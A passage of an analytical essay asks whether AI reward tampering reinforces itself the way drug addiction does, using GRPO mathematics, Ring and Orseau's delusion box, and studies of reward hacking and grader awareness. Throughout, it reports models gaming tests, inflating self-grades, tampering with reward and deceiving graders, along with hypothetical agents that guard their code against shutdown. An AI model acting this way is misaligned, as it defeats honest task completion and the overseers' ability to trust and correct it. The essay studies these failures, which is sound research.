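Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can predict what pressing it would do. That is practical for a button on a wall, but harder for an agent that writes code on the computer that calculates its reward. The trainer also has to judge when the agent is ready. The agent must be able to foresee the effect of pressing the button and have a goal that gives it a reason to object, and the second condition may be harder to check.

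Keeping the button away may not be enough if reward and the task differ even slightly. Christiano doubted that limited exploration would make an agent want the task instead of the reward unless the two matched perfectly in practice. Byrnes replied that an agent rewarded for a task early in training might come to want the task, the reward or both, and that an agent that wanted only the task could then avoid experiences that would change this. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible when reward always differs a little from the task. He gave the example of an agent that learns from human ratings, which can almost always score a little higher by working out what the rater will like than by doing the task well.

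This is specification gaming rather than tampering, because the rating process stays intact. But it can strengthen an agent's thoughts about where reward comes from without the agent first pressing a reward button. After those thoughts have been strengthened thousands of times, the agent may find a button attractive when it eventually encounters one. Byrnes answered that other features of training, such as techniques that penalize complicated solutions, could outweigh a small advantage in reward, though how often they do is an empirical question.

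### Agents that have read about reward

Turner's original case also relied on the order in which an agent learns things. Turner reasoned that reward-seeking would probably have to start early in reinforcement learning to become an agent's main goal, but at that stage the agent knows nothing about reward. Children similarly come to care about their friends and interests years before they hear of dopamine.

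Language models learn in the opposite order. They first train on large amounts of text, a stage called *pretraining*, and reinforcement comes later. By then they have already learned what reward is and trained on text about AI systems that seek it. Thoughts about reward can therefore be present from the first episode, and reinforcement can strengthen them. Turner, who said in 2022 that the effect of pretraining still needed analysis, has since withdrawn the argument for this reason.

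One commenter had tentatively doubted that the order mattered even without pretraining. If a large neural network contains weak versions of many possible motives from the start, an early one may not prevent the others from developing.

Knowing about reward is different from wanting it, as Byrnes's indifference to cocaine shows. But reading affects a language model more directly than it affects a person, because pretraining adjusts the same parameters that later determine the model's actions. Turner suggests that a model could learn from its reading that smart AIs always try to get reward, and come to regard itself as a smart AI. It would then tamper for the first time because it was acting as it believed smart AIs do. The nearest human parallel is perhaps the drug users Pickard describes for whom being an addict is part of their identity, though they had already taken the drug.

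Pretraining could also help Turner's case. A model that has read about reinforcement may be able to predict, before its first press, what pressing the button would do to it, which an untrained robot can't. Whether it refuses depends on what it already values. The table assumed that the untried button had a learned value of 0. If pretraining gave every press a value of 2 instead, an agent that foresaw value drift would score ten presses at 20 and ten turns of the task at 10, so it would press the button.

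Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, partly because it looks easy to produce deliberately, perhaps just by instructing a language model to put reward first. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously, and would count that prediction as wrong if a trained system met two conditions without instructions or demonstrations encouraging it to do so. Across varied tasks, the system would have to choose more reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time when it couldn't have both. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. A stricter version of the test would require the same behavior from a model that had never been trained on text about AI.

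These criteria are clear, but they apply only to agents that would give up the task for reward. An agent with Byrnes's weak drive might tamper whenever it would lose nothing by doing so, yet still pick the task when it had to choose between the task and reward. Turner's prediction could therefore hold even if first-time tampering were common.

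## Once an AI agent has tampered with its reward, does the behaviour reinforce itself as drug-taking does?

An agent may first tamper with its reward out of curiosity, by accident or because of something it has read. If the agent is then trained on the false reward, the training strengthens whatever the agent did to get it, much as a drug strengthens drug-taking. How close the resemblance is depends on which part of the learning process the agent has tampered with. An agent might learn to keep tampering even while its learning signal works as designed. This matters for the direct-hijack reply, which treats addiction as a special case because drugs act on the brain's learning signal itself.

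### Three places to interfere

One target of tampering is the recorded reward, the number that training receives as the agent's score. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes an inner reward, such as a judge's verdict on a chess game, from the reward the agent observes. If the agent sets its sensor to always report 1, it observes 1 even when it has lost and the verdict is −1. Everitt and colleagues also distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, both of which give training a false number. Input tampering is harder to check for because designers can't easily test how every state of the world will affect the inputs.

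An agent could also tamper with its learned estimate of future reward, the $V$ of temporal-difference learning. Suppose it raises its estimate for some situation from 1 to 10. Arriving there from a situation valued at 1 produces an error of 10 − 1 = 9, which strengthens whatever behaviour led there. But if the real reward is still 1, the next error is 1 − 10 = −9, and the estimate starts to fall back. Further learning therefore tends to undo this kind of tampering, which it doesn't do when the agent has tampered with the reward itself.

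Finally, an agent could change the update itself, setting how strongly training reinforces its behaviour regardless of the reward and the estimate.

In Redish's model, drugs belong to this last group because they add a prediction error that no expectation can cancel. In blocking experiments, however, cocaine behaved more like a large recorded reward. Incentive sensitization is closer to interference with the estimate, because it makes a cue more attractive without new learning, and Redish equates incentive salience with the value of a situation the agent can reach.

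The clearest cases of interference with the update come from experiments that use a laser to activate dopamine neurons. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) reports a blocking experiment in which this activation made rats learn about a redundant cue. To check whether the laser had simply made the sugar water more valuable, the researchers paired the laser with one of two equally attractive flavours, and the rats' preferences did not change. In another test, they replaced the sugar water with plain water. Rats that received the laser with the water kept coming for it, while other rats soon lost interest.

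Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, tested more directly whether dopamine stimulation acts as a reward or as a prediction error. They used a laser to activate rats' dopamine neurons whenever food followed a familiar cue, then added a second cue and kept the food and the laser the same. If the stimulation acted as extra reward, the rats should have come to expect it and learned little about the second cue. If it acted as a prediction error, they should have learned about the second cue anyway, because expectation could not cancel the error. The rats learned about as much about the second cue as about a control cue, while three comparison groups learned less. The experiment was small, with 36 rats in four groups, and the researchers allow that the same stimulation may act as a reward when animals have to work for it. Still, it is better evidence than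 the cocaine experiments for Redish's idea of an error that learning can't cancel.

### Eight attempts at one task

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which is now a common way of training language models on problems that a program can check. The older method PPO trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without this network. The model attempts the same task several times, and the group's average score serves as the expectation. Each attempt then gets an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely:

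$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the attempt's score, $\mu$ is the group's mean score, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of how spread out they are.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task. Seven complete the task and score 1 each, and one overwrites its score with 10. The mean is 17/8 = 2.125 and the standard deviation is about 2.976. The tampered attempt's advantage is (10 − 2.125)/2.976, or about 2.65. Each honest attempt's advantage is about −0.38, so training makes honest work less likely even though those attempts succeeded.

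A false score of 1,000,000 or 1.01 would give the same advantages. If the tampered score exceeds the others by $d$, it is $7d/8$ above the mean and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,d/8$, so $d$ cancels and the advantage is $\sqrt{7}$. A single honest success among seven failures would also get an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$.

Turner's account of the cocaine shard doesn't apply to GRPO, because the account relies on a huge reward producing a huge update. Under GRPO, one act of tampering has no more effect than one ordinary success on a hard task. But tampering may work on many tasks, and training will reinforce it on each of them.

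The next table shows what happens as tampering spreads through the group. The last column relies on a proof in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) that when every attempt is marked either right or wrong, the standard deviation of the marks sets the strength of the group's update. The result also applies here if we mark tampered attempts 1 and honest ones 0, because standardizing removes the effect of how far apart the two scores are.

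| Attempts that tamper | Advantage of each tampered attempt | Advantage of each honest attempt | Strength of the push towards tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

When all eight attempts tamper and score 10, every score equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Training then sets every advantage to 0, so the agent learns nothing from reward on that task. In Redish's model, a drug would still produce a positive prediction error even if the learner fully expected it.

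The tampering doesn't go away when the learning stops, though. If an honest attempt later appears among seven tampered ones, it gets an advantage of −2.65. If the model instead writes a false score of 1,000 in one attempt and 10 in the other seven, the first gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. Training can therefore push the false scores up, as a drug user may escalate the dose, even though the model has no tolerance to overcome.

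GRPO as originally described also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. If that copy rarely tampers, the penalty can pull the model back even when every advantage is zero. But the iterative version in *DeepSeekMath* regularly replaces the reference with the current model, which by then may be tampering too. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the penalty when a fixed program checks the answers, because such a program, unlike a learned judge, doesn't become less accurate as the model changes. This reasoning no longer holds if the model can edit the program.

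Fixing the flaw may not undo the damage quickly. Suppose tampering now scores 0 and honest work scores 1, but the model works honestly in only 1% of its attempts. The chance that a group of eight includes at least one honest attempt is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. In the other 92% of groups, every attempt scores 0 and the model again learns nothing. The rare honest successes get large advantages, so the model can recover, but recovery may take many attempts to start.

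### Methods that do not standardize

With other methods, the size of a false reward matters again. Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the average score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example, a false score of 10 then has an advantage of 7.875, and a false score of 1,000,000 has one of about 875,000. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other attempts, which gives the score of 10 an advantage of 9. Bay and Yearick show that the two methods differ only by a constant factor. In both, every advantage is still zero when all eight attempts tamper equally, because each score then equals the average.

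Liu and colleagues had a good reason to drop the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the division gives larger advantages on very easy and very hard tasks than on tasks where the model succeeds about half the time. But it also limits the effect of a single enormous score, and Dr. GRPO removes that limit.

DAPO, another variant, keeps the division but discards groups in which every score is the same, so a task on which the model always tampers would drop out of training. That would save computing time, but a trainer who looked only at the remaining tasks could miss the tampering.

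PPO and GRPO also clip their updates, which limits how far repeated training on the same attempts can change the model. But clipping has no effect on the first update after each set of attempts, and *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per set.

A simpler safeguard would cap every score at 1 before training uses it. Tampering would then score no higher than honest success. It would still outscore the other attempts on tasks the model usually fails, where a false score of 1 among seven zeros gets an advantage of √7.

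### What would make a machine more like a brain?

A learned value function makes a machine's learning more like that of Schultz's monkeys. If this function, PPO's second network, predicts a reward of 1 and tampering brings 10, the error is 9. As the network learns to predict 10, the error shrinks to zero, as it does when the monkeys come to expect juice. If the model then goes back to honest work in the same situation, for a reward of 1, the error is 1 − 10 = −9, and training discourages the honest work until the estimate falls. This is the closest these methods come to withdrawal, although the calculation doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

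The value function also makes tampering easier to unlearn once the reward is repaired. If it still predicts 10 for a tampering attempt that now scores 0, the error is −10, even if every other attempt also fails. In GRPO, there is no error if all eight attempts in a group fail equally. The brain may be somewhere in between, since Redish notes that dopamine neurons respond much less strongly to a missing reward than to an unexpected one. Redish also says that simple decay of learned values is a poor model of how animals stop seeking a reward, because the behaviour can return later.

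Value estimates can also lead training to reinforce the steps before tampering. If a model tampers after opening the folder that holds the scoring program, the estimated value of having the folder open rises, and training then reinforces whatever tends to lead there. Drug cues become attractive in a similar way. Basic GRPO, however, gives every word of an attempt the same advantage, so it reinforces opening the folder no more than an irrelevant remark made earlier.

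Brains also keep learning, whereas developers commonly fix a language model's parameters after training. With fixed parameters, tampering during later use can't reinforce itself, however large the false reward. The model might still tamper because training had already made it likely to. An agent that keeps learning as it works could learn to tamper after its developers had finished testing it.

Memory weakens this contrast. An agent with fixed parameters might save a note that editing a certain file raised its score, then read the note before its next task. The note makes tampering easier but doesn't give the agent a reason to tamper, much as Byrnes can read about cocaine without craving it. But if the agent already tends even weakly to seek higher scores, the note may be enough to make it tamper again. The tampering can also affect the agent's parameters if developers later train it further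 on records of its work.

The closest match to Redish's drug would be an agent that could alter the update. Suppose it adds 0.5 to the advantage of every tampered attempt after the comparison with the group. When the agent tampers in all eight attempts, each has an advantage of 0.5 instead of 0, so training continues to strengthen tampering. Under the cleaning robot's rule, a robot that tampers in 99% of attempts would, after 1,000 more tampered attempts, work honestly in about 0.3% of them, down from 1%. The probability of tampering rises more slowly as it nears 100%, but honest work still becomes rarer and the behaviour harder to reverse.

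An agent that can control its own updates would have options that a drug user doesn't. It could set the updates to zero to protect its present goals, or strengthen only the behaviour it wanted to keep. This control could therefore lead to something like addiction, or to the opposite, where no reward can change the agent.

### No tolerance and no hangover

Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh list tolerance and withdrawal among the signs of substance addiction. An AI agent that tampers with its reward needn't develop tolerance, because a false reward of 10 is still recorded as 10 on the thousandth occasion. But a learner can become stuck without either, as Redish's simulated agent did when it came to prefer its drug. We therefore can't assume that machines are safe because they lack these signs.

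Harm to the body also limits drug use. A person who is intoxicated or ill becomes worse at finding money and drugs, and an overdose can end the behaviour. An AI agent can tamper with its reward without damaging anything it uses to think or act. Tomasik (2014), in an essay on how animals and machines might fake their rewards, suggests that boredom and diminishing returns keep animals from exploiting one source of reward until they die of exhaustion or thirst. A machine would have these limits only if its designers or its training supplied them. Tomasik expects simple learners that wirehead by accident mostly to get stuck and achieve little, like a light-seeking robot pressed against a bulb.

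The lack of harm also removes a reason to stop. The man in Grietzer's example turned against ketamine because it ruined his studying. If an agent can falsify its score in a second and then finish its task, the tampering may not interfere with any of its other goals.

Other differences favour the developers. They can restore a copy of the model from before it began to tamper, which no doctor can do for a patient. This only helps if they also fix the flaw that allowed the tampering, since the model may otherwise find it again. They can also run thousands of copies in the same situation to see how often tampering occurs, or move the scoring program to a computer the agent can't reach.

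### The delusion box

Some agents would keep tampering without any reinforcement. One example is the reward-maximizing agent in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which chooses to use a "delusion box" that lets it rewrite its observations before it receives them. Reward runs from 0 to 1, so the agent programs the box to show a constant reward of 1.

The agent needs to be fairly sure that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability that it does, and $\bar r$ the average reward the agent expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, if we generously assume a perfect reward of 1 in worlds without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

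$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5, it needs to be about 67% sure, and if it expects 0.9, about 91% sure. It can become that confident by exploring its surroundings.

Hibbard's comparison of this agent to Olds and Milner's rats doesn't hold for repeated use either. Stimulation strengthened the rats' tendency to seek more of it, but using the box doesn't change the goal of Ring and Orseau's agent, so the agent uses it again for the same reason it did the first time.

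Ring and Orseau compare the agent to a human drug user but note that, unlike the human, it can still reason and receive information about the world. This is because it needs to falsify only the part of its observations that contains the reward. They think two of their other agents are more like people on drugs. One pursues a goal defined by its observations and the other tries to predict its observations correctly, and both stop receiving information about the world because they replace what they observe. Only their knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly, because false observations would teach it nothing.

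An agent that can still reason may try to protect its false reward. In a later version of the thought experiment, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that under certain simplifying conditions, the reward-maximizing agent then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its code, because the agent can give itself the maximum reward as long as its code survives. Such an agent would look after itself and avoid anything that might switch it off, unlike Rossi and Stutz's rats, which neglected food and water for stimulation.

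Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) that these arguments aren't complete proofs. Neither they nor the formal models of Everitt and colleagues show whether training would produce such an agent.

As an alternative, Hibbard proposes an agent that bases its goals on its model of the world instead of on its observations. For example, Hibbard wants the family dogs to be happy, and can judge that they probably are even when they are out of sight. Falsifying what Hibbard sees of the dogs would not make them happier. Hibbard accepts that such an agent might experiment with the box. This would be harmless for an agent with fixed goals, but an agent that learned from every reward could end up wanting to use the box again.

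### Does the direct-hijack reply carry over?

The reply works for an agent that edits its own update. If the agent adds 0.5 to the advantage of every tampered attempt, the behaviour that follows results from the edit and is not fair evidence of what ordinary reinforcement produces. The same is true of what rats learn because a laser has activated their dopamine neurons.

It fails for tampering with the recorded reward. In the example with eight attempts, the learning process worked as designed. It compared the scores and strengthened the attempt with the highest one, and it could not distinguish a forged 10 from an earned one. The false reward enters through the ordinary channel, so a machine needs only a way to change its score, and no special chemistry, for tampering to be reinforced.

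A defender of Turner could answer that a forged reward is still interference, since nobody meant the agent to receive it. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it changes the reply from a claim that something has disrupted learning to a claim only that the reward came from the wrong source. Turner's thesis would then apply only to agents that can't tamper with their own reward, whereas people worry about wireheading because capable agents may be able to.

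A narrower part of the reply does transfer. Reinforcing an act of tampering doesn't prove that the model wants reward. The √7 in the example strengthens everything the model did in that attempt, such as opening a file and changing a number. The model may learn only to edit that file, as a person may learn to reach for a cigarette. To test whether it has learned only this habit, a trainer could freeze the model's parameters, move the score to a different file and tell the model where it is. A model with only the habit would keep editing the old file, but one that wanted a higher score would edit the new one.

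## What have trained AI systems done when they could alter or game their reward?

Language models often cheat at tasks, and some reason at length about what their graders will reward. Researchers have rarely caught a model altering its reward signal, except in experiments that made this very easy. A model might cheat to get reward or for some other reason, so Turner and the critics draw opposite conclusions from the cheating.

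### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

In a later essay defending the thesis, Turner argues that the phrase "reward hacking" has confused the debate by covering two different things. In *specification gaming*, an AI finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing code that contains the answers the tests expect. In *reward optimization*, an AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function. The original thesis was only about reward optimization, and Turner describes the behavior observed so far as "basically pure specification gaming". Turner almost confused the two as well, and had drafted a post conceding that the observed cheating disproved part of the thesis.

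Reward optimization doesn't have to involve tampering, though. Suppose two models hard-code the expected test answers. One does it because it predicts this will bring the most reward, and the other because training strengthened a tendency to get tests to pass. Only the first is optimizing reward, but their code is identical. Similarly, we can't be sure from watching someone search for heroin whether they want the drug or its effect on their brain.

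Turner thinks the reasoning that many language models write out before they act doesn't settle whether reward is their goal. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may only mean "to do well", or may be imitating texts in which AIs talk about reward. It may also want reward as a means to something else, and it contradicts the thesis only if it wants reward for its own sake.

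Some gaming scores so poorly that reward optimization is a poor explanation for it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models play simple grid games without telling them the goal or the scoring rules. In one game, the player is supposed to do laps of a circuit but scores by stepping on arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a single tile, even after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. It scored 9.4 on average, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which did the laps, scored 24.1. A competent reward optimizer would have done the laps. GPT-5-mini's loop looks more like a habit, though the model had not practised the game and could see only its last four steps.

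### When models could tamper

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested reward tampering directly in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. Turner says they tried to nudge Claude gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the function was clearly broken. Turner takes this as support for the claim that reward is not the optimization target, and even a rate several times higher would be low.

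Even at that rate, 10,000 attempts would have about a 91% chance of including at least one case of tampering, which training on the false reward could then strengthen. The study is also old for this field, and today's models know far more about how developers train them.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarize news stories. They used REINFORCE, which Turner's thesis explicitly covers, and had the models grade their own answers. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward, which made tampering as easy as possible. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward depended on how good the answer was.

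When Llama's reward was its own grade for its summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the true quality of the summaries stayed at about 0.05. With an external grader, quality was about 0.20. Llama had mostly abandoned the task, much as some of Rossi and Stutz's rats gave up food for brain stimulation. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the arithmetic right.

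However, models also overrated their summaries when their grades didn't affect the reward, by about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence. The rest doesn't show that the models wanted reward either, because REINFORCE would make high grades more likely whether or not a model knew that they determined its reward. Researchers could test whether a trained model wants reward by telling it that low grades now bring reward and seeing whether it switches. Africa and Ting compared models trained under different rules, but didn't change the rule for a model that had already learned to inflate its grades.

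One of the grid games had a milder opportunity to tamper, a bucket that made every tomato look watered. Çağatan and Zhao think GPT-5-mini took advantage of it, because its observed score averaged 13.3 while its true score was 3.4. But the highest possible observed score was about 55, so the model got only a fraction of the false reward available.

### Training on tasks that models can game

Further training on a flawed reward usually makes gaming worse. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models on the observed scores in their grid games, those scores rose, but the hidden scores that measured what the designers wanted did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, which let the models quickly find a strategy that earned some reward and settle on it before discovering a better one. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration and more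 precise credit assignment did not fix the problem.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) came close to testing Grietzer's prediction that an agent will turn away from a tempting reward that conflicts with what it already values. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution that included a rule against ever gaming an evaluation. They then trained it on programming tasks that rewarded gaming. They gave the same programming training to a copy that had never learned the constitution, and its rate of cheating on one set of impossible problems rose from 3% to 38%. The models that had learned the constitution also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following it.

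This is evidence against Grietzer, but it isn't strong. On another set of programming problems, the constitution hadn't reduced cheating even before the models trained on gameable tasks, so the rule may never have become a value that applied to programming. On short writing tasks, where the constitution had reduced gaming from the start, those models still gamed less than the other copy after the same training. So a value may survive in situations unlike the ones where training rewards breaking it, as shard theorists would expect.

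*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which Højmark and colleagues cite, showed that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can make it misbehave in other ways. A partial remedy is to instruct the model to misbehave during training, so that cheating no longer goes against its instructions. This fits Turner's story of the kidnapper, whose victim could avoid becoming an addict by sincerely pretending to be saving a puppy. In both cases, what the learner learns depends on what it believes it is doing when the reward arrives. But the remedy can have undesirable side effects, and it doesn't show what goals the model ends up with.

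### Models that think about their graders

The evidence that most challenges Turner's claim comes from ordinary training. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the abilities of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. As this stage went on, the model reasoned more about what would earn reward and who might be checking, and it searched its environment for a grader more often. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which it mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

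Successful cheating in training remained very rare during the same period, so tampering and gaming contributed little to the growth in the model's thoughts about reward. Training can evidently strengthen such thoughts long before an agent tries tampering, even if, as Pope and others argued, it can't strengthen tampering itself until then. Turner now accepts that training can strengthen thoughts about reward this early, because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement begins.

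A model can think about a grader without wanting its approval. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews the published transcripts and questions whether they show this kind of reasoning at all. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves say that such reasoning is not harmful in itself. They also tested o3 with some of the tests that had revealed broader misbehaviour in MacDiarmid's study, and found no such misbehaviour.

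Safety training had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model's motives changed or it only stopped writing them down. In another test, where a high score would prevent the model from being deployed, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

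Researchers can also look inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. Højmark and colleagues summarize two findings by Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader but didn't mention one. With Claude Fable 5, suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned. The second finding is stronger, because it shows the representation helped produce rewarded behaviour. REINFORCE doesn't require a policy to represent reward, but this model had learned to represent the grader and use that representation. It could still have been using the grader's preferences as a guide to doing the task well.

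### Addiction tests for language models

Researchers have now run rough counterparts of devaluation, choice and punishment tests on language models, mostly without having addiction in mind.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI came closest to devaluation, though they changed what models believed would be rewarded rather than what an outcome was worth. They trained copies of o3 checkpoints (versions saved during training) on thousands of invented documents. One copy was taught that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. Each copy was then given a programming task that it could finish only by promising a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then using it.

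| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's promise-breaking was not a fixed habit, since it nearly stopped when the model's beliefs changed. The model was more like Hogarth's smokers, who immediately chose tobacco less often when it was worth less to them. The test can also distinguish the goal of pleasing the grader from that of pleasing the leadership, whereas devaluing cigarettes can't distinguish wanting the cigarette from wanting the effects of nicotine. But the test doesn't distinguish pleasing the grader from finishing the task, because the model did both when it broke its promise.

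Other tests by the same researchers avoid this problem by using trivial coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the grader and another authority called for different styles, later o3 checkpoints sided with the grader more. Their preferences among the other authorities changed much less. Training on gameable tasks had a similar effect. It increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 percentage points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

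These are the best experiments so far on whether reinforcement makes models aim for reward. But the o3 results come from a single training run, before safety training, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues also use "reward-seeking" more broadly than Turner uses "reward optimizer". Their term covers models that seek a grader's approval only to protect some other goal, and models that respond to a monitor after training has ended.

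*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a LessWrong post about the same o3 checkpoints, describes a test much closer to Turner's choice between reward and pizza. The instructions ask for an even number, but a hint indicates that an odd number will be rewarded, so an odd number would earn the reward without completing the task. The late checkpoint gave odd numbers more often than the early checkpoint or the released version of o3 did. It also worked out the hint when the researchers wrote it in a notoriously unreadable programming language, so it wasn't just following the most obvious cue. It still used the hint some of the time when they told it that doing so would be misaligned.

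Such a simple test is easy to misread. No reward depended on the answer, and the model may have treated the hint as a puzzle it was meant to solve. It typically considered almost every plausible explanation of what the researchers wanted. Unlike rats in addiction experiments, models may change their choices because they suspect what is being studied. In a related test on a newer model, gpt-5.5, Højmark and colleagues found that adding one line prompting the model to think about being tested turned a preference for the grader's style into a slight preference against it.

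The researchers also tested threats of punishment in the toy environment. They threatened to audit the model's answers, then told it that humans would read its reasoning whenever it used the hint. The late checkpoint responded somewhat to the threats but still used the hint some of the time, and it sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff. This is much weaker evidence than that from Pascoli's mice, which kept stimulating their dopamine neurons after feeling the shocks. The model was never punished, so its persistence may show only that it didn't believe the threat.

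*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how cheating can persist without any training on reward. Vaid gave teams of agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and told them not to cheat. Among agents built on one model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. The models' parameters were fixed throughout, so reinforcement could not have caused the change.

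Vaid also ran something like a devaluation test by adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Copying fell from 96% to 68%. Continuing after a reward is gone is weak evidence of habit in a language model, although researchers might have called it a habit if rats had kept working this much for a worthless outcome. These agents had no history of repeated cheating that could have formed a habit. The teammate's code had shown them a method that worked, and many wrote that its acceptance implied permission.

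The effect lasted only as long as the agents remembered the accepted cheat. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The habit mostly didn't spread through the notes, though in principle it could have. Cheating also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

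Some experiments imitate addiction more directly. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had language models gamble and found that they took more risks when they could choose their bet sizes or set their own profit goals. Asking a model to set a goal roughly doubled how often it went bankrupt, and had a stronger effect than telling it to maximize reward. This gives little reason to think that a desire for reward drove the gambling. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour.

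*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies ruled out the possibility that the machine was extending patterns from its training text. A language model trained on many accounts of gamblers who chase their losses can continue such a story without anything like a gambler's craving. The same objection applies to a model that talks about maximizing reward. It applies less to changes that training on a reward produces, such as the grader's growing influence on o3, because the earlier checkpoint had presumably been trained on the same texts.

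A convincing addiction experiment would first let a model learn to tamper from the rewards of tampering. It would then start a new conversation to clear anything the model remembered, and only after that devalue or punish the tampering. Among studies that describe language models in psychiatric terms, Schulz and Scheuber found none that had produced the psychiatric state through the consequences of the model's own actions, without text describing that state.

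### Has training produced a reward optimizer?

Turner's first prediction is that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. To refute it, a model trained in the ordinary way would have to pass the 70% threshold for choosing reward over the task and also try to influence the reward signal, such as by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Turner would accept a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication as evidence.

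The second, stricter prediction would fail only if there were also evidence that the model wasn't acting out a stereotype of AI. Researchers could get this evidence by testing a model that had never read about AI, by reliably removing the stereotype from a model, or by credibly analysing how the behaviour arose.

None of the experiments described above refutes either prediction. The table compares the three closest candidates with the conditions for the first.

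| System | Chooses reward over the task | Comes from ordinary training | Tries to influence the reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | Almost never tampered | Doubtful, since researchers nudged it towards tampering | In 8 of 33,000 trials, by Turner's count |
| Self-grading models of Africa and Ting | Not tested | Partly, but their own grades were the reward | Yes, by inflating the grades |
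| Checkpoints of o3 tested by Højmark and colleagues | Acted to suit the grader in 39–42% of transcripts | Yes | Often looked for the grader and read it |

The 87% figure for broken promises doesn't count towards the 70% threshold, because the model broke its promise in order to finish the task. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That looks like an attempt to deceive a grader, which is closer to trying to influence the reward signal, but one case is little evidence of what the model would reliably choose.

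The requirement that the model try to influence the reward signal makes the first prediction harder to refute than the original thesis was. In 2022, Turner defined a reward optimizer purely by its choices. A model that always gave the odd number would fit that definition, at least on that task, but it would count against the prediction only if it also tried to influence the reward signal. So the prediction could still hold even if training produced many models that put a grader's approval ahead of the task.

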